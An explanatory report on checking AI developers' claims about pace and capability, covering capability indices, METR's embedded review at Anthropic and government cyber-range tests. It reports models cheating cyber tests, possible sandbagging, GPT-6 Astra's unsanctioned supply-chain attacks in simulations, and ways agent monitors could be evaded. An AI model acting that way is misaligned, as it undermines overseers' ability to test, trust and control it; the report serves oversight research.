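The number *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model that is one unit more capable should score 73%, and a model that is two units more capable should score 88%. A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale if enough other models link the tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that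 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Critics object that the resulting points have no fixed size. The difference in capability between a score of 50% and one of 73% depends on the formula, and another curve that fitted the results about as well would space the models differently. The zero is also arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call a model with 165 points 10% more capable than one with 150. Test designers also write benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the measure changes along with the models.

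This matters less for a ceiling, which only requires the index to rank models correctly, than for a speed limit of so many points a year, which would need points of equal size. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of comments, shows how hard the slope is to interpret. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. According to nostalgebraist, that was an acceleration at OpenAI, and Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may mean that AI had begun to speed up research, or merely that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. A rule based on the slope would treat both cases the same.

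Even a ceiling needs more precision than the index offers. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 at 152.0 with a range of 149.0 to 157.0, so it would be unclear whether the model had crossed a limit of 155. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer method that gives better-founded ranges, but the uncertainty remains. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5.5 also disagree. Its Transparency Hub gives the model a general capability score of 169.12, while Kaplan's chart gives it 177.4. Different settings or a different version of the index could explain the gap, but it is larger than the 4.7-point improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

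Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research and how much humans are still involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models.

### Limiting the research itself

Stein-Perlman thinks capping what a model can do is the wrong approach because researchers keep discovering better methods while a cap is in force. If a rival steals those methods, the pause probably ends at once. He would rather limit the computing power that goes into AI research. His second choice is a delay before companies use new models.

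Unlike a limit on loss or Anthropic's training delay, a cap on research computing would slow small experiments as well as large training runs. The cap would have to apply to a company's total use rather than to each training run separately. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold at which California and New York laws place duties on developers. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any one run. The cap also could not stay fixed for long, because better methods get more progress out of the same chips.

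Waiting periods don't require a measure of capability, so they avoid disputes over loss and indices. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays progress by a few weeks. The weakness is that the wait starts when training ends, and developers save usable versions of a model long before then. Staff could do research with one of those versions and switch to the finished model after the wait.

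Safety cases set a standard of argument instead of a number. Pachocki wants developers to have these arguments ready, and to have tried to find flaws in them, by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68–0.70 range. A good safety case could account for a model's particular capabilities and safeguards, which no single number can. But a company that writes its own case also chooses the evidence, and a busy reviewer may struggle to notice what is missing.

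| What the rule limits or requires | How a developer could game it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Measure it early, or move the work to reinforcement learning | Evaluators with the pretrained model and their own test text |
| Capability index | Test unreleased models with poor tools | Evaluators who can test internal models themselves |
| Waiting period | Use unfinished versions, or split one large upgrade into many small ones | Evaluators with records of internal use |
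| Computing power for AI research | Book research as customer service, or rent chips through another firm | Cloud providers and auditors with access to job records |
| Safety case | Leave out unfavourable evidence | An outside reviewer who can refuse approval |

### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how it develops its models rather than on what they can do. The figures cover the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. The values come from 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary that also explains what outside checks would require.

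| Measure | Reported value | What an outside check would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research, August | Claude led 26% of the work, at least collaborated on over 90%, and did none fully on its own | A common method, and a check of the AI judge by a third party or another company's model |
| Oversight of agents, August | Monitors covered 100% of actions and blocked 0.002%; people reviewed about 50 cases a week | The monitors' detection rate for known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to get past them |
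| Computing power, 13–20 July | Safety research received 6% of what went to AI research | Published definitions, and a second classification of a random sample |

The first measure bears most directly on pace, because Amodei's case for slowing down rests on AI building its own successors. It depends on an AI judge that sorts work into levels, and the difference between "collaborates" and "leads" is small. A company that wanted a lower figure could have an employee approve each of Claude's decisions and call the work collaboration. The measure can also rise without any change in speed. Before Anthropic published its figures, a reader objected in a comment on Redwood Research's blog that such shares don't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If Claude runs a thousand minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share goes up while progress may hardly change.

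The oversight figures are the hardest to interpret. About 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, and monitors blocked 1 action in 50,000. Such a low rate could mean the agents nearly always behaved well or the monitors missed most of what went wrong. A company could reach full coverage with a monitor that never flags anything. An evaluator could test the monitors by planting known misbehaviour among the agents' actions and counting how much of it they catch.

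Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Auditors can count chips and hours, but they would have more trouble deciding which jobs count as safety research. The July figure also covers only a single week, and a company that chose its own week could choose a favorable one.

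The company says it expects these numbers to change if the industry coordinates on pacing, and plans to let several outside organisations monitor them. But outside access alone won't make the evidence public. When METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed of the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

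None of these quantities measures a single dangerous skill, so claims about a particular skill still need tests of that skill. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are close in general ability but far apart at finishing exploits, and loss on a company's code would probably not reveal the biology knowledge missing from the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. A developer could stay within every limit on pace and still train its next model to write exploits, or it could leave out that training and get no credit for doing so.

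## METR inside Anthropic: checking by outside evaluators with staff access

Catching most ways of gaming a limit on pace requires access to a company's unreleased models and internal records. In August 2026 Anthropic gave such access to a small team from METR, a nonprofit that had already tested several of its models. METR published its main findings on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

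### What embedded evaluators are for

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Amodei made such evaluators the first step of his September plan and called them the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods produce the behaviour it intends. In November he added them to his proposals for legislation, alongside a separate requirement for testing and auditing.

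Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records. Most of what they find stays confidential, but their agencies can order the bank to change its practices.

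METR has no such powers. It works at Anthropic by invitation, and its influence comes mainly from what it publishes. Secrecy therefore weakens METR much more than it weakens a bank examiner.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. The company is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong, own no shares in the company and don't depend on it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators are meant to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

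### Pay, access and control of the text

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. It does not need Anthropic's money because it is funded by donations, and its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, any access it gets still requires Anthropic's permission.

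The terms have differed between reviews. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that METR had agreed to before the October announcement.

| METR's review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text | What it did |
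|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit it | Not stated |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after its comments |
| AI's effect on research, 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

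Anthropic had the most control over the October review and redacted nothing. This is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because METR had seen only one document, which may have contained nothing worth hiding.

The November terms also gave METR the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without those rights, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

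Companies have a legitimate security reason to limit what information evaluators take away. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. An evaluator who works on the company's own machines doesn't have to store the company's secrets elsewhere.

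### Is Anthropic's research speeding up?

Amodei's main reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to build its own successors. METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speedup came from AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they saw scores for unreleased models and the dates on which models became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model may help with research for weeks before the public hears of it, and some models never go on sale.

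For its main measurement, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index, and compared two rates:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about the difficulty of benchmark tasks. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic's models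 are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later rise look steeper.

After combining this measurement with the other evidence they had seen, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the limit to well-specified tasks, which matters because nobody knows how far gains on such tasks carry over to open-ended research.

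The cause of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. By that estimate, if the rate has doubled, other factors alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times its old level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

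In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it need not conflict with a doubling of overall progress. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a project's time is work that the model makes 12 times faster, and the rest is waiting for experiments to run. Then

speed-up of the project = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12)

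If *f* is 55%, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. The formula leaves out the benefit of trying more ideas. One researcher told METR that this was now happening because each idea took less time to implement.

The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but only weak evidence of exactly how much. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers reported early signs of such contributions.

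### The evidence readers did not get

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but the redacted evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions more serious, because an outside expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

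Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is better than ordinary commercial secrecy, because a report that revealed a more efficient training method would speed up other developers. But the same reason would justify hiding almost any evidence about the pace of research, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

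METR's access still revealed an estimate that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had obscured. In that version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

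The public statement was probably true but would still have given readers the wrong impression. Embedded evaluators are well placed to catch this because they can compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

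Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts. She says companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, so "verifying" them achieves little. She wants evaluators to investigate the important questions themselves instead and publish what they find. Other companies could then copy practices that work, outside scientists could join the debate about standards, and readers could tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to its host.

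Only part of the evidence behind the November assessment could be published. If a second evaluator with the same access studied the redacted material separately and also arrived at about 2, readers would have more reason to trust the figure, and no more secrets would have to be revealed.

### The review of the February report

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave readers more to check, although METR had less access. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate.

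Most of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR pointed out that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

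Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, and METR published a second review of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic but did not assess whether the company was right to withhold it.

Anyone could follow METR's reasoning about the survey in May and judge whether its objections were fair. Readers had to take more on trust in November, when METR knew far more. A company could get both kinds of check by asking evaluators to review its public argument as well as its private data, as Anthropic did with the August report.

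### Looking for a skill that should be missing

METR's November assessment measured general progress. An evaluator with the same sort of access could test a developer's claim to have held back a particular skill, but would need different records.

| Claim | What an embedded evaluator could examine | How a false claim might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks | The reinforcement learning tasks and how often the model practised each | Staff classified security exercises as ordinary programming |
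| Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill | Saved versions of the model from before and after the reduction | Anthropic supplied versions that made the effect look larger |
| OpenAI filtered dangerous biology out of its open-weight model's training data | The filter, the removed documents and a sample of what remained | The filter missed the same facts in another language or format |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Usage records and the projects behind them | Researchers used an unfinished version of the model |

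The first check could start with a random sample. If a fraction *q* of the training tasks teach security skills, the chance that a sample of *n* tasks contains none of them is about

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 1% of the tasks teach security skills, a sample of 100 would miss them all 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time. A small team could manage to read 300 tasks, even at a company with thousands of training environments.

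The calculation assumes that the evaluator has the full list and can recognise a security task. Anthropic could leave tasks off the list, so the evaluator should compare it with the records of jobs that ran. Searching for words such as "exploit" would be quicker than sampling but would find only tasks with honest descriptions. Anthropic should also define "security task" before anybody starts counting, because more access would not settle the borderline cases.

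METR's assessment did not include several of these checks. As Brinsa notes, METR relied on documents and interviews, and did not ask to run the unreleased models. That was reasonable for a study of research speed, but an evaluator checking that a model lacks a skill should choose the tools and run the tests itself, because a company's own scores show only a lower bound on what the model can do. SecureBio would be better qualified than METR to do this for biology.

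Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had a practical reason, but the check would have tested its published claim that 6% of its AI research computing went to safety, which outsiders still have only the company's word for.

Even a cooperative company may not tell evaluators about a problem, because it may not know the problem exists. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so reading its documents during those months would have suggested that the classifier was working. A direct test might have revealed the gap.

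METR has done direct tests of this kind on other safeguards. In March it reported that a staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs. A permanent evaluator could have gone back to check them.

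### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic chose METR, decided what it could see and can decide whether to invite it back. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, and it disagreed with Anthropic on important points in its reviews of both risk reports. This is decent evidence that METR doesn't just approve whatever it is shown. An evaluator without an established reputation might find it harder to be so blunt.

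Job offers create another conflict. One member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic during the period in question and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires it to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Anthropic's rule against owning shares does not cover job offers, which may be a bigger temptation in a field where few people have the right skills and companies pay far more than nonprofits. Banning evaluators from joining the company for a year or two after an assessment would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

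It would be better if someone other than the company's managers chose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, could do this. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. A government agency would be even more independent, but it would need to hire people who understood the evidence.

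### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

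The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something the company has not agreed to share. A company can also apply a confidentiality rule more strictly to people who embarrass it. To decide between these explanations, outsiders would need to see the messages, the rule and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

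Whichever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. The interviews in METR's Anthropic assessment helped explain the numbers, but evaluators would learn little from such interviews if staff feared for their jobs. A company could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing which topics employees may discuss with evaluators and letting evaluators speak to them without a manager present.

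### What the law requires

Contracts set most of the current terms. Anthropic can decline METR's requests, and METR can publish only within the terms it has agreed to. A stronger contract could list the records Anthropic must give METR and require several months' notice before Anthropic ends METR's access.

According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence publicly pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei describes the accord more loosely, as having "advocated" steps similar to his own. Neither account mentions a penalty for breaking the pledge. A company could also keep the pledge by hiring a reviewer but showing them very little.

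Three sets of rules have more force, although only the European one comes close to requiring outside review.

| Rules | Outside review | False statements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they use outside reviewers, but need not admit any | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No general duty to admit outside reviewers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
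| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | The code calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions; regulators can demand access to a model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to regulators | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A lie about withholding a dangerous model might break this rule, but Anthropic's statement that it had "experimented with efforts" to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill would be almost impossible to prove false. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the law's threshold for training compute, so the law may not cover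 claims about them.

A $1 million penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size. At its annualised revenue of $47 billion in May, that is about 11 minutes of sales. The European maximum would be roughly $1.4 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about whether to cheat.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. METR, a private organisation, is not one of these recipients, so an employee who gives it a confidential document would need protection from another source.

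The European code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early enough and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can do this work. But under the Act itself, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses them access. These powers are much closer to Amodei's banking precedent than METR's invitation is.

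### Grading the strength of an audit

"Independently evaluated" can describe ten days of access to a model or eleven weeks inside the company. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

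METR's November assessment went deeper than an ordinary pre-release test but fell far below the highest level. Anthropic could refuse requests, METR did not test the unreleased models, and the assessment depended on Anthropic being honest about its records.

The level of auditing a claim needs depends on what the company would gain by lying. A limited audit may be enough for Anthropic's statement about Opus 5's training. The company published scores showing the model was dangerous anyway, and gained little from the claim. A secret training run during an industry-wide pause could be worth billions of dollars. Auditors checking for one would have to assume the company might hide it, and would want evidence that did not come from its staff.

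## British and American government cyber tests, and how far scores predict real attacks

METR could study Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access. Governments can check claims about cyber skill in another way, by having a model attack a simulated network and measuring how far it gets. Britain's AISI has tracked this skill since 2023 and publishes many of its results. The United States finished a framework for similar tests in August 2026. Both governments rely on developers to provide unreleased models voluntarily.

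### How AISI builds a cyber range

A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but an attack on a real company can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's experts therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to exploit one flaw to reach the next. Each test starts with the intruder already on the network.

According to The Decoder, the range called The Last Ones imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords and has to find flaws, steal login details, move from one machine to another and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

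Counting steps gives testers more information than a pass or a fail, but if a model gets stuck early, they can't see how it would have done on later steps. Mythos Preview at first failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. AISI warned that the failure was little evidence about the model's skill with such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first. A developer who wanted a model to look harmless could keep its score low by choosing a range with a hard obstacle near the start.

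### Results since Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, with a budget of 100 million tokens for each. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

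In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. That version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. The model improved without a new release, so the results of a government test on an early version may not apply to the version customers get.

Opus 5 later completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI has since moved to harder ranges, some with basic defences.

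AISI also tests what models do without being asked. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. In OpenAI's own test at Astra's release, the model never attacked the surrounding systems to cheat. Both results can be correct because the scenarios differed, but customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks before AISI published its result.

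### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model's true success rate on a range is *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of *k* successes in *n* attempts = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The usual 95% range for the true success rate, *p*, excludes values that would make the observed result too unlikely. If the true rate were 6.7%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time. If it were 65%, the model would succeed three or fewer times in ten only 2.5% of the time. Three successes in ten are therefore compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%.

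| Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 | 44–97% |

The ranges overlap widely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 completions would still appear about 37% of the time, and one at least as large as that between 3 and 8 about 7% of the time. Real progress looks much more likely when the newer version's success on Cooling Tower and the step counts are also considered. But a developer who said it had cut a model's success rate from 60% to 40% could not prove it with so few attempts. Testers would need nearly 100 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that cut.

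A run of failures is weaker evidence still. The highest true rate that would produce ten failures in a row at least 5% of the time comes from

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A model that fails all ten attempts at a test might still succeed in about a quarter of attempts over the long run. Suppose its true success rate is 10%. It would score 0 out of 10 about 35% of the time, yet an attacker who used it for 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network, repeated failures might alert someone, but the attacker could spread the attempts over 20 companies.

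A government test can establish danger more easily than restraint. One success is enough to show danger, but to put an upper limit of 1% on a model's success rate, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes. At the input price Anthropic charged Glasswing partners, $25 per million tokens, 300 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost $750,000 before any discount for repeated text. The result would also apply only to the network tested, with the tools and budget used, and more attempts on that network wouldn't show how the model performs on others.

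### How much the budget changes the score

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed the attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so under a lower limit every model would have appeared unable to carry it out.

AISI found a similar effect on shorter tasks. It estimates a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that the model completes four times out of five. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one other recent model. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

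If testers set a low token limit, the longest attacks are the first they miss. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs testers more than the last. Attackers face the same rising costs, but attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford.

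Testers can plot a model's score against the tokens it has used to see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test that allowed too few tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this with AISI's data in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They counted a model as still improving if a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point to its score, at the rate seen just below the token limit. On the shorter cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a few steps and the newer Mythos Preview near the maximum score.

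A developer claiming restraint would want to show a plateau like Sonnet 4.5's, though the plateau might disappear with better tools. AISI runs its shorter tasks with a simple set of tools and says this lowers the scores.

### The American framework

The American tests began with an executive order of 2 June 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a framework for testing, before wider release, how well advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said the government had finished the framework by the deadline and was holding talks on the next steps. The government invites companies to take part but cannot compel them.

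CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, is the obvious body to do the work. In July it published a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found less capable at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. It had also tested Z.ai's models. Governments don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, so they depend on goodwill mainly for American companies' unreleased models, which the framework is about.

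A voluntary test could support a claim of restraint if the company submitted the version it meant to sell, along with a copy without safeguards, early enough for testers to make long and repeated attempts. The testers would have to publish the number of attempts and the budget with the score. A company with something to hide could send an early version, as Mythos Preview's two sets of results show, or decline to take part. Outsiders could not tell whether a company that declined was hiding something or protecting trade secrets.

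A bad result would also matter only if somebody acted on it. The company's own policy might require a delay, but if the company released the model anyway, the government would need some other power to stop it, such as the export controls it has already placed on Mythos 5.

### Why a range is easier, and sometimes harder, than the real world

AISI's test networks have mostly lacked the staff and software that monitor a well-run network, and the model starts inside them. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

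*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how an AI defender affects attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 on two simulated networks. Claude took over the first, a company network of 13 machines, with or without a defender. This took about 9 hours over two sessions with no defender and about 12 hours against the strongest one. A smaller defending model hardly helped, and Claude won in under 5 hours. On the second, a military network of 15 machines, Claude took over no machines in nearly 7 hours against a defender.

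Without a defender, the attacker eventually took over the military network too, but it had four sessions totalling 48 hours. The fairer comparison is with the first of those sessions, in which it took three machines in about 4 hours. With a defender, it took none in a longer session. This suggests that the defence helped, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could be luck.

Real systems can also be easier for a model than a range, particularly when skilled people direct it. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform and found a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Epoch AI quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks as saying that the newest models did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a company's own systems) in under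 three weeks. The company sells security products, so it has some incentive to report an impressive figure. Neither result shows that a model could have broken in unnoticed on its own.

A model's behaviour can also distort its score. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one study tried to get round the rules of AISI's cyber tests, at a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers who count a success won this way may overstate the skill they meant to measure, but if they reject it they may miss a real ability to find a route nobody planned. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, hiding ability that retraining is meant to uncover.

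### Three quantities that a score can be mistaken for

People use cyber scores to argue about three different things: what a model can do without safeguards, what the public version will do for a customer, and what attackers achieve with it. AISI's cyber ranges mainly measure the first. AISI assessed GPT-5.5's safeguards separately, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

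A rough formula connects them. Let *N* be the number of attacks that people attempt with a model, *b* the share that the safeguards fail to stop, and *p* the chance that the unblocked model succeeds against a real target. Then

expected number of successful attacks = *N* × *b* × *p*

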